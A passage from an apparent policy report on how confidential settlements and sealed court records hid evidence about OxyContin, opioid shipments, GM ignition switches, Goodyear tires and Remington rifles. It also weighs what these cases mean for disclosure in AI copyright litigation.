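State governments do not always demand disclosure when they settle. West Virginia settled with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in 2004, and Kentucky did so in 2015. Both settlements left the company's internal documents out of public view. Both states later joined a national settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family. It took effect in May 2026 and requires the company and the family to publish more than 30 million documents.

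### West Virginia's sealed evidence

In 2001 West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue over OxyContin. It accused the company of convincing doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids because a single dose gave 12 hours of steady relief. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reports that Purdue gave the state's lawyers thousands of pages of memos, marketing plans and notes from sales calls, under a protective order. When Purdue asked Judge Booker Stephens to dismiss the case, the two sides agreed that the state would file its response and evidence under seal. Stephens ruled in 2004 that the evidence could convince a jury that Purdue's sales pitch was dangerously false. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, and the evidence stayed in a courthouse vault.

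State law required Stephens to weigh secrecy against public access and to explain his decision, but he did neither. He told Reuters that he had sealed the case because "both sides agreed and asked me to". Frances Hughes, the state's chief deputy attorney general at the time, said the state had accepted Purdue's requests so that it could get the evidence it needed without a long court fight. In suits filed between 2001 and 2007, at least 16 other judges let Purdue's documents stay sealed without explaining why.

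Stephens sealed the evidence before the parties settled, so the settlement did not create the secrecy. But the settlement canceled the trial, where the state would have presented its evidence in open court, and left nobody in the case with a reason to ask the court to unseal it.

The sealed documents showed that OxyContin often wore off well before 12 hours, leaving patients in pain and withdrawal until the next pill. When doctors raised the problem, Purdue's sales representatives advised larger doses. Other records from the case concerned an attempt by officials of the state's employee health plan to restrict OxyContin to terminally ill cancer patients. AJMC's *WVa Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic* reports that Purdue paid rebates to Merck Medco, a company that managed drug benefits, to prevent such limits.

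Two people who had seen Purdue's documents in other cases tried to get evidence to regulators or the public. Philip Thomas, a lawyer in Mississippi, had received more than 250 boxes of documents and wanted to send 21 of the documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2010 a judge refused to allow it, agreeing with Purdue that the documents were confidential trade secrets. Purdue told Reuters that it had given the FDA "all or most" of them. David Egilman, a doctor who had been an expert witness against Purdue, went to court to make the Massachusetts attorney general release evidence from her office's investigation of the company. He withdrew the request in 2012, after a hostile hearing, because he feared that a loss would set a precedent.

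The evidence became public in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* published a report based on copies of sealed records. Stephens then began releasing the West Virginia file to news organizations that asked for it, and many later lawsuits cited the documents.

### Kentucky's promise to destroy its copies

Kentucky sued Purdue in October 2007, after opting out of a settlement tied to the company's guilty plea in a federal criminal case. In December 2015, Purdue agreed to pay the state $24 million, and the attorney general agreed to destroy the state's copies of the 17 million pages of documents Purdue had produced or return them to the company, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*. But some of those documents were also in the court's file in Pike County, where they remained under seal.

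One of them was a 337-page deposition of Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue. Lawyers had questioned him that August, four months before the settlement. According to ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition*, the deposition was probably the only time a member of the Sackler family had testified under oath about the illegal marketing of OxyContin.

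STAT, a health news site, asked the court to unseal the file in March 2016. Judge Steven Combs agreed that May (KFF Health News, *Ky. Judge Unseals Secret Documents About Purdue's OxyContin Marketing*, 2016), and Purdue appealed. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the order in December 2018 (Armstrong and Joseph, *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules*, 2018). The appeals court found a strong public interest in records that involved a settlement with a government agency. Purdue then asked the Kentucky Supreme Court to intervene. While that request was pending, ProPublica obtained a copy of the deposition and published it with STAT. The transcript shows that in 1997 Sackler agreed with a sales executive who did not want to correct doctors' mistaken belief that OxyContin was weaker than morphine.

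In August 2019, the state Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to WUKY's *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public* (2019). It had taken STAT more than three years to open the file, although the trial judge had been willing to open it within two months.

The public archive of opioid documents holds only 281 documents from the Kentucky case. Some of them came from a public records request by Antoine Lentacker, a professor at the University of California, Riverside. STAT's motion could open only what was in the court's file, not the copies the attorney general had agreed to give up.

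Purdue still had its originals, however, and other plaintiffs could demand them. By early 2019 it had supplied more than 45 million pages confidentially in the national litigation. The destruction clause therefore probably did more to delay the public's access to evidence than to eliminate evidence. It also removed a set of documents from a government office that was subject to public records law and whose later attorneys general might have wanted to publish them. An AI developer could ask a state for the same clause.

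### Secrecy and the death toll

Reuters gives the number of Americans who had died of opioid overdoses since 1999 at several points in this history.

| Date | Event | Deaths since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | West Virginia sues Purdue | 16,000 |
| 2004 | West Virginia settles and the evidence stays sealed | Nearly 65,000 |
| 2008 | Annual OxyContin sales pass $2 billion | 135,000 |
| 2012 | Egilman withdraws his request | 223,000 |
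| 2016 | The *Los Angeles Times* reports on the sealed records | About 310,000 |
| Late 2017 | Opioid suits from across the country reach one federal judge | 350,000 |
| Mid-2019 | The Sackler deposition is public | About 500,000 |

The 2016 figure adds the 245,000 deaths that Reuters counts between the sealing and the leak to the earlier 65,000.

These dates show that the evidence was secret while the epidemic grew, but not how many people would have lived if Stephens had refused to seal it. The deaths include overdoses from other companies' pills and from illegal drugs such as heroin. A lot of damaging information about Purdue was also public. News and government reports had described its aggressive sales tactics, and in 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to misrepresenting the risk of addiction. OxyContin sales passed $2 billion the next year.

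Changes in prescribing do not closely match the dates of disclosure either. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, opioid prescriptions peaked at about 255 million in 2012 and had fallen to about 215 million by 2016, the year of the leak. Deaths kept rising as prescribing fell, because more people were dying from heroin and illegally made fentanyl.

Still, the sealed evidence undermined a claim Purdue was using to sell OxyContin. A doctor who knew that the drug often wore off early might have chosen another painkiller instead of a larger dose, and an insurer might have refused to pay extra for it. Katherine Clark, a member of Congress who investigated the epidemic, told Reuters, "We don't know how many lives we could have saved", but she believes earlier disclosure would have reduced prescriptions.

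Secrecy probably caused deaths, mostly in the years when prescribing was still rising, but the figures are too limited to estimate how many. It is even harder to separate the deaths due to the settlements from those due to the earlier sealing orders. West Virginia's settlement probably mattered most, because an open trial in 2004 or 2005 would have revealed much of what other judges were keeping sealed.

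### The fight over pill-shipment data

In late 2017 the federal courts began sending opioid lawsuits by cities, counties and Native American tribes to a single judge, Dan Polster, in Cleveland. The defendants were drug makers, distributors and pharmacy chains. To learn who had sold what, the plaintiffs subpoenaed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for its ARCOS database, to which companies must report their sales of controlled drugs, including the buyer, the drug, the date and the number of doses.

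Polster's protective order allowed the plaintiffs to use the data only for the lawsuits and for law enforcement. The parties could redact it from court filings, and the plaintiffs would have to return it to the DEA when the litigation ended. If anyone asked a county for the data under a public records law, the county had to notify the DEA and the companies so they could object. Polster said a trial would be public, but he repeatedly pressed the parties to settle before trial. If they had all settled while the order was in place, the public might never have seen the data.

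The DEA objected even to giving the plaintiffs the data, but Polster ordered it to produce records from 2006 to 2014. He found that market data more than three years old "carried no risk of competitive harm". With the data, the plaintiffs identified companies they had not known to sue and dropped others they had sued by mistake.

*The Washington Post* and HD Media, which owned the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* in West Virginia, then asked three of the counties for the data. Polster refused, this time accepting that the data was confidential business information and crucial to law enforcement. According to Courthouse News, he described discovery as "a private process" meant only to help with trial preparation and, in this case, "global settlement discussions".

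The newspapers appealed and won in June 2019. In the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019), Judge Eric Clay wrote that Polster had done "a complete about-face" on how sensitive the data was. Clay suspected that Polster might have wanted to use the threat of publicity as "a bargaining chip in settlement discussions", which would have been improper. The court held that the companies and the DEA had not shown good cause for a permanent ban on disclosure. Polster could still withhold particular records related to ongoing investigations, but he could not bar disclosure of the whole ARCOS database or order the plaintiffs to destroy or return it at the end of the case. Kentucky had accepted a similar term for Purdue's documents. The court also vacated the orders letting the parties seal or redact court filings, because Polster had not given reasons for them. One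 of the three judges dissented in part.

The Sixth Circuit could judge the value of the data because some of it was already public. In 2016 HD Media had obtained West Virginia's figures from the state's attorney general through a separate case. Reporting based on shipment data showed that distributors had sent 20.8 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone to two pharmacies four blocks apart, in a town of about 3,000 people. A single pharmacy in another town, with 406 residents, received nearly 13 million doses between 2006 and 2012. That is about 32,000 per resident, though many buyers presumably came from elsewhere.

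The figures already public gave only the weight of drugs shipped to broad areas, so no one could have used them to identify either town's pharmacies. HD Media's reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and a congressional committee investigated. Neither the DEA nor the companies could point to any harm from the publication.

Polster then lifted the protective order for data through 2012, as the Sixth Circuit noted that August. *The Washington Post* published the national figures, which recorded about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills over seven years.

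The newspapers could request the counties' copies under state law because counties are government bodies. Reporters covering most AI copyright cases can't do this, because the plaintiffs are private parties such as Sony or the authors suing OpenAI. But the ruling would help anyone asking a court to unseal figures on a developer's early models, since the judges gave little weight to claims that releasing old business data would cause competitive harm when the companies could not describe that harm.

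### Settlements that require publication

By 2019 some state officials were trying to publish Purdue's documents. Massachusetts had sued the company and wanted to release its complaint without redactions, and news organizations asked the court to allow it. Purdue's lawyers argued that disclosure would cause outrage and embarrassment. Judge Janet Sanders replied that the material would come out one day and that she was "not sure why it shouldn't be sooner rather than later". She released the complaint, which quoted a 2012 internal analysis acknowledging that stronger pills "very likely" carried a dose-related risk of overdose, but the analysis itself stayed sealed.

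Most of the evidence in that complaint came from documents Purdue had produced confidentially in Cleveland, according to ProPublica. A state with its own case was therefore able to publish part of what the other plaintiffs had to keep confidential.

States also began to make publication of documents a term of settlement. In February 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey settled with 47 states, five territories and the District of Columbia for $573 million. UCSF's *New Documents Show McKinsey's Role in Opioid Epidemic* announced the release of more than 114,000 documents from 2004 to 2019 under that agreement. They show how McKinsey helped Purdue, Endo, Johnson & Johnson and Mallinckrodt try to sell more opioids. A settlement with a consultant can expose the plans of clients that have not settled.

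The drug makers' own files are much larger. In 2022, the archive released 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids that was then in bankruptcy (Kurtzman, *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*, 2022). The UCSF Industry Documents Library expects several million from Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray called Subsys, and about 1.9 million from Teva and Allergan (*January 2025 Updates*, 2025). The first Insys releases cover the origins of its paid speaker program and reimbursement center, both prominent in lawsuits against the company. A 2024 agreement to resolve federal investigations of Endo also requires disclosure, according to the library's *Endo Documents*.

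Purdue's documents have taken the longest. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and two years later a court approved a plan that included a public repository. Purdue Pharma (2021) promised that the repository would open with 13.7 million documents and eventually hold tens of millions. These would include millions that the company had never produced in any legal case, and hundreds of thousands of privileged documents from the years when it developed and promoted opioids. Purdue said the tobacco repository, by contrast, contained no privileged documents. It did not mention the roughly 39,000 documents that a Minnesota judge made the tobacco companies release despite their claims of privilege.

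In June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected the plan because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. The ruling also blocked the disclosure terms, which were part of the plan. A court confirmed a new plan on November 18, 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026). The objection to protecting the Sacklers from these lawsuits had delayed disclosure by almost five years.

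Under the new $7.4 billion settlement, Purdue and the Sacklers will make more than 30 million documents public, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026). A 14-member board, including Minnesota's attorney general and a lawyer chosen by the committee of unsecured creditors, will oversee the disclosure. The collection comes to about 100 million pages, according to Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*. Purdue Pharma (2025) called the repository larger than the entire tobacco industry's. It will have more documents, but the tobacco archive already held 103 million pages in 2024.

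### The Opioid Industry Documents Archive

UCSF, which also runs the tobacco archive, operates the Opioid Industry Documents Archive with Johns Hopkins University. Court orders and agreements with state attorneys general authorize them to publish documents from the litigation. Settlements of the states' lawsuits paid part of the cost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The archive also accepts trial transcripts, depositions and documents that reporters and researchers have obtained through public records requests.

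Tasker reports that the archive grew from 3.1 million documents at the end of 2023 to more than 6 million two years later. Purdue's 30 million documents would make it about six times as large. UCSF's library published an average of 240,000 documents a month when it processed Juul's papers. At that pace, the Purdue collection would take more than ten years, so the archive will probably need more staff or faster methods to make it available to researchers soon.

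Removing private information causes part of the delay. Near the end of the Juul project, the library still had documents that needed "time-consuming and complicated" redactions of personal details, though the archive made no redactions to the Kentucky documents. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Collection Development Policy* (2023) describes its material as "publicly-disclosed documents", which suggests that companies, states and courts normally decide what to withhold as privileged before the archive publishes anything. The terms of each settlement therefore affect what the public can see more than the archivists' own rules do.

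Researchers have used the archive to study how prescription opioids reached people who had no prescription for them. Earlier work had concentrated on users, who often got pills from friends or relatives. *The Opioid Industry Documents Archive*, an article by the archive's directors, describes research by Lentacker that used the documents to study wholesalers, pharmacies and rogue prescribers higher up the supply chain, where there were well-known warning signs. Journalists also use the archive, and *USA Today* based its reporting on a batch of Insys documents released in December 2022.

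### Why the states' terms changed

West Virginia and Kentucky accepted secrecy for much the same reasons that private plaintiffs do. West Virginia wanted the documents quickly, and Kentucky wanted to end an eight-year case. Kentucky already had 17 million pages and Sackler's testimony when it settled, so it did not need to promise secrecy to get evidence. It gave up its copies as one of the concessions it made to settle.

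The two states received $34 million between them, while Minnesota alone will get $59 million from the 2026 settlement. Disclosure probably helped increase the settlement amount, since the leaked documents informed hundreds of later suits, but so did the growing death toll and the states' decision to negotiate together.

Disclosure also became less risky for the companies. In 2004 Purdue could expect other states to sue, which gave it a strong reason to keep West Virginia's evidence hidden. By 2026 nearly everyone with a claim had already made one, and the settlement resolved those claims together. Purdue was also about to hand its operations to a new company in which the Sacklers had no role. Insys and Mallinckrodt had gone through bankruptcy too, though McKinsey agreed to disclosure and stayed in business. By the time the companies had the least to lose from publishing their documents, it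 was too late for the documents to prevent most of the harm.

OpenAI is closer to Purdue's position in 2004. It faces many unresolved suits and could face more, so the nine states suing it would probably have to give up a good deal of money to get its documents published now. Character.AI may be an easier case, because it is already in bankruptcy and Kentucky, which is suing it, could ask for a public archive this time.

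## Product defects: hidden hazards and how common secret settlements are

Recalls have definite dates, so measuring the time between a settlement and a later recall makes it easier to judge how long a secret settlement could have delayed a warning. For General Motors' ignition switches, the settlement that has drawn the most attention came only five months before the recall. Evidence about Goodyear's tires and Remington's rifles stayed hidden for more than a decade, though settlements were only partly responsible.

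### The General Motors ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old in Georgia, died in March 2010 after losing control of her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt. WTOP reports that police first thought she had driven too fast and hit standing water. But the car had stalled a few days earlier, and its sensors showed that the ignition had slipped into the "accessory" position just before the crash. In that position the engine and air bags lose power. Her family faced a claim from the other driver. They hired Lance Cooper, a lawyer with a one-man practice, and sued GM.

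Documents that GM produced in discovery showed that its engineers had known about the problem for years. GM had sent dealers a bulletin explaining how to fix the switch if a customer complained, but it had not recalled the cars. ABA Journal's *Solo practitioner 'single-handedly set the stage' for massive GM recall* reports that thirty people gave depositions in the case, and that when GM held back some of the documents Cooper wanted, he got a court order for them and later asked the judge to punish GM for not fully complying.

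An investigator working for Cooper compared parts and made the most important find, that the switch in Melton's car differed from the switches in later Cobalts. GM had not given the new design a new part number, so anyone who searched crash records by part number could have missed the difference. World Socialist Web Site (2014) adds that, according to a document released later, GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved the design change in April 2006.

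The Meltons settled confidentially in September 2013, for an amount later revealed to be $5 million. On February 13, 2014, GM recalled almost 800,000 Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. On February 19, Cooper wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, that other GM models were also faulty. Claims Journal's *Georgia Lawyer Convinced GM to Recall More Cars* (2014) reports that GM more than doubled the recall on February 25. The recall eventually covered 2.59 million cars.

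The Melton settlement therefore delayed the warning by at most five months, if at all. Cooper's evidence probably helped bring about the recall, and the settlement did not stop him from writing to the regulator, though he wrote only after GM had started recalling cars and may have felt less free to do so earlier.

GM's own silence lasted longer. *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* summarizes the deal that ended a federal criminal investigation in September 2015. GM admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA and the public about the potentially lethal defect from spring 2012 until about February 2014. It could have warned drivers at any time in those two years, regardless of its agreement with the Meltons.

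NHTSA said it had not forced an earlier recall because GM had not told it in time how the switches and the air bag failures were connected. But in 2007 the agency had considered investigating why air bags in Cobalts and similar cars failed to inflate, and decided against it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, notes that GM had also recalled some Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles in 2004 because they could stall, after a long dispute with NHTSA. GM and NHTSA therefore both had reason to treat stalling as dangerous, even without knowing of the link to the air bags.

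The number of deaths linked to the switch rose sharply once people knew about it. When Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in June 2014, the count was at least 13. A compensation fund then received 4,343 claims and accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2015). These were the fund's decisions, not court findings. Many of the additional deaths had presumably happened years earlier, when relatives had no reason to suspect the switch.

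GM's lawyers saw claims from across the country, so they were better placed than any one family to notice a pattern. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Valukas found the lawyers had failed to heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages. Settling each case separately can hide a hazard from outsiders, but it doesn't explain why a company fails to act on what its own lawyers have seen.

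The Meltons later asked GM to cancel the 2013 agreement and sued again, alleging that it had hidden evidence to get them to settle. A judge refused to dismiss the new suit in August 2014 (Crisco, 2015, *GM Settles Key Georgia Wrongful Death Ignition Switch Suit*), and the family settled again the following March on confidential terms. Authors in the *Bartz* class might try a similar argument if Anthropic's statement about its commercial models proved false. But the Meltons' allegations drew on facts that had become public after they first settled, and the authors would need a comparable source of evidence.

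### Goodyear tires and Remington rifles

Goodyear made the G159 tire from 1996 to 2003, and many large motor homes ran on it. More than 40 lawsuits alleged that the company knew the tire was unsafe on them. Jalopnik's *Goodyear Senior Execs OK'd Settlements Acknowledging Its RV Tire Failed* reports that senior managers authorized settlements while acknowledging internal tests in which the tire could not handle highway speeds.

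The regulator, NHTSA, saw little of this until a court allowed Goodyear's records to be released to it. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2017 and explained that Goodyear had not been required to report many of the claims. It also said that data from the lawsuits was "sealed under protective orders and confidential settlement agreements", so the people who had sued could not send it to the agency. This is unusually direct evidence that secrecy in lawsuits kept safety information from a regulator, though NHTSA does not separate the effect of the settlements from that of the protective orders.

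Consumers had sent NHTSA ten complaints, and Goodyear had reported nine claims alleging one death and 13 injuries. According to CBS News' year-by-year figures, the agency's later letter to Goodyear listed 95 allegations of death or injury, 38 of them from 2002 or earlier. If NHTSA had received those 38 at the time, it might have investigated about 15 years sooner.

In one of the lawsuits, the protective order outlasted the settlement. The Haeger family settled with Goodyear in 2010, and their lawyer then learned from another case that the company had withheld test results. The protective order from their first suit was still in force when a later suit reached an Arizona state court. Public Justice's *Haeger v. Goodyear* says that Goodyear had marked nearly everything it produced as confidential. In April 2018 a judge ruled that the public's need for information about the tire far outweighed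 Goodyear's need for secrecy, but an appeal delayed the release. Goodyear, which denied that the tire was defective, recalled the tires in 2022.

The Remington cases concern the Model 700, a popular hunting rifle that could allegedly fire without anyone pulling the trigger. In 1988, one went off in the hands of 13-year-old Brock Aleksich in Butte, Montana, and wounded his brother in both legs. The family sued in 1991 and settled in 1995, and the court then sealed the whole file. In October 2000, about 85 miles from Butte, a Model 700 killed nine-year-old Gus Barber as his mother released the safety catch. Gus's father, Rich, said, "Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive" (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), *[Sealed Document]*).

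The Aleksich case fits the usual account of a harmful secret settlement better than the Melton case does, because the court closed the file after the settlement and it stayed closed while people kept using the rifles. Still, an open file would have helped the Barbers only if they had heard about the earlier lawsuit, and a court file in Butte might have gone unnoticed. Secrecy also extended well beyond this settlement. Reuters reporters Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* that judges had been sealing evidence about the trigger since the early 1980s.

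Rich Barber asked the Montana court to open the Aleksich file, and it ruled on his request in September 2012. A judge in a Missouri class action then refused to keep Remington's documents secret. Barber planned to use that ruling to seek the release of documents from older cases, but Jaffe (2016) reports that Remington agreed to disclose them before he could file. The legal group Public Justice put more than 118,000 documents online. According to Bryant's *Gun Owners Need to Claim Free Trigger Replacements ASAP*, they showed that the company had known about the trigger problem for decades. Remington continued to deny that the rifles could fire on their own. By the time the evidence came out, people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths.

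Unsealing records can also help regulators improve a product that is not subject to a recall. Judges in suits over GM vehicle rollovers had long sealed records showing that the company knew stronger roofs would save lives. Levine and Girion recount that a Los Angeles judge released them in 2004 at the request of plaintiffs who wanted to share them with regulators. The federal government strengthened its decades-old roof standard in 2009, but given the five-year gap, the records may have been only one of several reasons for the change.

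### The social media trial in Los Angeles

In January 2026 a young woman known as K.G.M. was about to take four social media companies to trial, accusing them of designing their products to be addictive. Snap settled with her on January 20. TikTok reached an agreement in principle a week later, hours before jury selection began, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial, and the jury found both negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

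| | Snap and TikTok | Meta and YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| What K.G.M. alleged | Public | Public |
| What they agreed or had to pay | Undisclosed | $6 million |
| Did they defend their conduct before the jury? | No | Yes |
| Finding on negligence | None | Negligent |

The jury decided only about Meta and YouTube, the two companies still defending themselves, so the verdict does not show that they behaved worse than Snap and TikTok, which had settled. Much discovery had taken place before the settlements, so lawyers with similar cases may already have had Snap's and TikTok's documents. The public mainly lost the chance to hear those two companies' witnesses questioned and to learn whether the jury would have believed them.

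Later settlements made the public record more uneven. In May, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled a school district's suit, leaving Meta to face trial alone, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026). TikTok and YouTube also settled the second Los Angeles test case in June. Anyone who compares the companies by how much damaging evidence is public is partly measuring how often each chose to settle. The same caution applies to Suno and Udio.

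### Two studies that seem to disagree

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studied how common sealed settlements were. Its report, *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004), examined 288,846 civil cases that ended in 2001 or 2002 in 52 of the 94 federal districts. The researchers searched the docket sheets for the word "seal", read the promising ones in full and then checked the documents. They found 1,270 cases with a sealed settlement agreement, or 0.44 percent. The rate for copyright cases was three times as high, at 1.35 percent, but this amounted to only 29 cases.

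The complaint was public in 97 percent of the 1,270 cases. The researchers also learned important settlement terms in 18 percent of the cases, and from these they concluded that sealing an agreement generally hid only the amount paid.

Reuters reached a much less reassuring result in 2019. Its reporters used machine learning to search 3.2 million federal civil suits for sealed filings, and found them in at least 65 percent of product liability cases. To see what judges were sealing, they then reviewed the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product suits from the previous 20 years. These included nearly 250,000 death and injury claims. In 55 of the 115 groups, or 48 percent, someone had filed evidence about health or safety under seal, according to Claims Journal's *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep its Secrets* (2019). The judges gave no explanation in 85 percent of those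 cases.

These results are compatible because the studies counted different things.

| | Reagan and colleagues | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 288,846 civil cases of all kinds | 115 very large groups of product suits |
| What they counted | Settlement agreements filed under seal | Safety evidence filed under seal |
| Share | 0.44 percent | 48 percent |

Reagan and colleagues counted only agreements filed with a court, and they point out that parties usually don't file confidential agreements. Those that are filed often come from unusual cases. Some involve children or others whose settlements need a judge's approval, and in about 11 percent of the 1,270 cases, the agreement reached the court only because one side accused the other of breaking it. An ordinary private settlement, such as Universal's with Udio, could be completely confidential and never appear in the count.

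The study's count of sealed agreements could miss many confidential settlements. Federal courts recorded about 22 percent of the civil cases that ended between 1997 and 2001 as settled. At that rate, roughly 63,500 of the cases in the study would have settled, or 50 for every sealed agreement the researchers found. Nobody knows how many of those settlements were confidential. The true number of settlements was probably higher, because courts also record some as voluntary dismissals.

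The researchers were looking for settlement agreements, so they also reasonably excluded cases in which the only sealed papers were attached to motions, such as motions for summary judgment. But Reuters found safety evidence in papers of this kind. A federal case could have had hundreds of pages of test results under seal, ended in an unfiled confidential settlement, and still counted in the 2004 study as a case with no sealed agreement.

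The public also learns less from an open complaint than it might expect. The Meltons could allege that their daughter's car had stalled, but they needed discovery and an expert to find out that GM had changed the switch.

Reuters' figures are also limited because the reporters usually could not read the sealed documents and had to judge the contents from unredacted passages and public descriptions. The figures come from very large product suits, which are more likely than other cases to involve safety evidence. Reuters showed that evidence was often secret before a case ended, and much of it stays secret because nearly all of these cases end before trial. It did not measure how many people settled confidentially.

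A Stanford-led study by Engstrom and colleagues examined more than two million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011. About 3 percent had at least one sealed document, as did about 10 percent of those that reached summary judgment. Judges granted around 90 percent of requests to seal. That high rate could mean that lawyers ask only when they have good reason, so the researchers also read more than 600 sealing orders. Half did not mention a legal standard, and only 3 percent made a specific finding of fact.

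The other side neither openly supported nor opposed three-quarters of the requests. A plaintiff's lawyer gains little from arguing at length over whether the public may read an exhibit. Judge Martínez-Olguín's review of individual redactions in *Bartz* was therefore far from typical, at least by the standards of those years. In a less prominent case, a developer would probably have found it easier to keep the size of its training data secret.

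### The cases nobody hears about

None of these figures shows how often a confidential settlement hides a danger. Academics do not know how many claims end with promises of silence or what those promises usually say (Stanford Law School, 2026). The GM, Goodyear and Remington examples cannot show how often dangers are hidden either, since people know about them only because secrecy failed.

Publicly known cases can lead people to overestimate or underestimate how often secret settlements hide serious hazards. In an invented example, companies sign 1,000 confidential settlements, 50 of them hide evidence of a serious hazard, and the evidence later comes out in five. A reporter who studies only those five may conclude that secret settlements usually hide hazards, although 95 percent of them do not. If a defender of secrecy counts only the same five as harmful, he will miss the other 45.

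The known cases also involved unusually persistent people. Cooper kept demanding documents after GM resisted, and Barber was still seeking records more than a decade after his son's death. Some evidence reached the public only because someone took a legal risk. David Egilman, the expert witness who later tried to release Purdue's documents, gave *The New York Times* records about Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. In 2007, he agreed to pay the company $100,000 to settle the matter. About a year later, Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the drug.

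A dangerous product also keeps injuring people, and each injury can lead another lawyer to request the same documents. Copying a book for training data causes no physical injury, and the book's author may never learn of it, so later lawsuits are less likely to expose copying that a settlement hid. The lack of a known AI case in which a settlement hid important evidence is therefore only weak evidence that there has been none.

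## Rules and settlement terms that keep evidence public

Several existing rules can keep evidence public when a case settles, or make it public without a lawsuit. Most address other problems, such as unfair class settlements or dangerous products, so they cover training practices only partly. The parties can fill some of the gaps by agreeing to disclosure in the settlement.

### Court approval of settlements

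Under Rule 23(e), a judge can approve a class settlement only after holding a hearing and finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The parties must also notify the class and let its members object. In *Bartz*, the administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, and the court received 54 objections or comments, according to the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

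The rule protects class members, and anything the public learns is a side effect. Judge Martínez-Olguín weighed the payment against the risk of losing at trial, and also considered the quality of the lawyers and the reaction of the class. The extensive discovery counted in the settlement's favor because both sides knew the facts when they agreed on a price. Whether anyone else would see the evidence was not part of the test. One objector asked her to make the parties go to trial, and she refused.

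People outside the class cannot object. Martínez-Olguín struck any objection from a non-member, so a researcher who wanted Anthropic to document its datasets before deleting them would have had no standing to ask. Judges can approve a class settlement, reject it or tell the parties what would make it acceptable, but they cannot rewrite it. The class's lawyers have little reason to ask for disclosure on the public's behalf, because the court sets their fees mainly by the benefit they win for the class.

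A judge can also press for openness in an individual settlement if the parties want something from the court. In 2019 seven publishers sued Audible over a feature that displayed the text of audiobooks. The parties settled the next year and asked Judge Valerie Caproni to seal the agreement but keep the power to enforce it. She refused twice and told them to reveal more or do without the court's supervision. According to Publishers Weekly, they then published everything except the sums paid. The terms were mostly routine, though one limited both sides to a short agreed statement.

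Caproni's approach would work on an AI developer that wanted a court to supervise a license or an injunction, but it would not have worked on Universal and Udio, which could end their case without asking the judge for anything.

### Motions to unseal

Anyone can ask a court to open a sealed file, even without a claim against the developer. News organizations usually intervene in the case for that limited purpose. The RCFP guide describes a Seventh Circuit ruling that a newspaper should have been allowed to intervene to challenge the sealing of a settlement. In the Eleventh Circuit, an outsider can contest a seal even if the settlement called for it. The request can come after the case has ended, as the Miami Herald's did in *Giuffre*.

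These motions have a good chance of succeeding when the parties have filed the document and can give only general reasons for secrecy. The Third Circuit has held that a general interest in encouraging settlement does not justify sealing a filed agreement. The Seventh Circuit has written that "[c]alling a settlement confidential does not make it a trade secret." A California appeals court requires proof that disclosure would cause serious injury, even if the agreement has a confidentiality clause.

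The public usually cannot get discovery material that was never filed in court. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that pretrial depositions and written answers are not a public part of a civil case. It let a judge bar a newspaper, itself the defendant, from publishing what it had learned in discovery. An outsider can still ask the judge to loosen the protective order, as the newspapers did for the opioid shipment data. But that would only allow private plaintiffs, such as the authors suing OpenAI, to share the documents, not require them to.

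Outsiders also have little time to act. The protective order in the authors' case against OpenAI allows 60 days for returning or destroying the documents. In that time, a researcher who first hears of the case when it settles would have to find a lawyer and persuade a judge to preserve them.

Outsiders could more easily ask for openness when the judge signs the protective order, but they are rarely there. Stanford Law School's *Transparency in Litigation* reports that federal judges granted 95 to 97 percent of the protective orders that both sides requested. Stanford's *The Litigation Transparency Project* reports that judges made no substantial change to more than three-quarters of the 300 such orders the researchers reviewed.

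A settlement can also create new public records. The Second Circuit treats reports on whether a party is complying with a settlement as court records that the public has a constitutional right to see, subject to privacy and safety concerns. The Raines, who are suing OpenAI in a California state court, want an independent monitor to audit the company every quarter. The Second Circuit's ruling does not bind that court, but a similar suit in New York's federal courts could end with a monitor who files reports with the judge. If the monitor reported only to the company and the family, the public would not have that right.

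### Anti-secrecy laws and the "public hazard" test

An anti-secrecy law is a statute or court rule that limits confidential settlements or the sealing of court records. Most older ones apply only where secrecy could endanger people.

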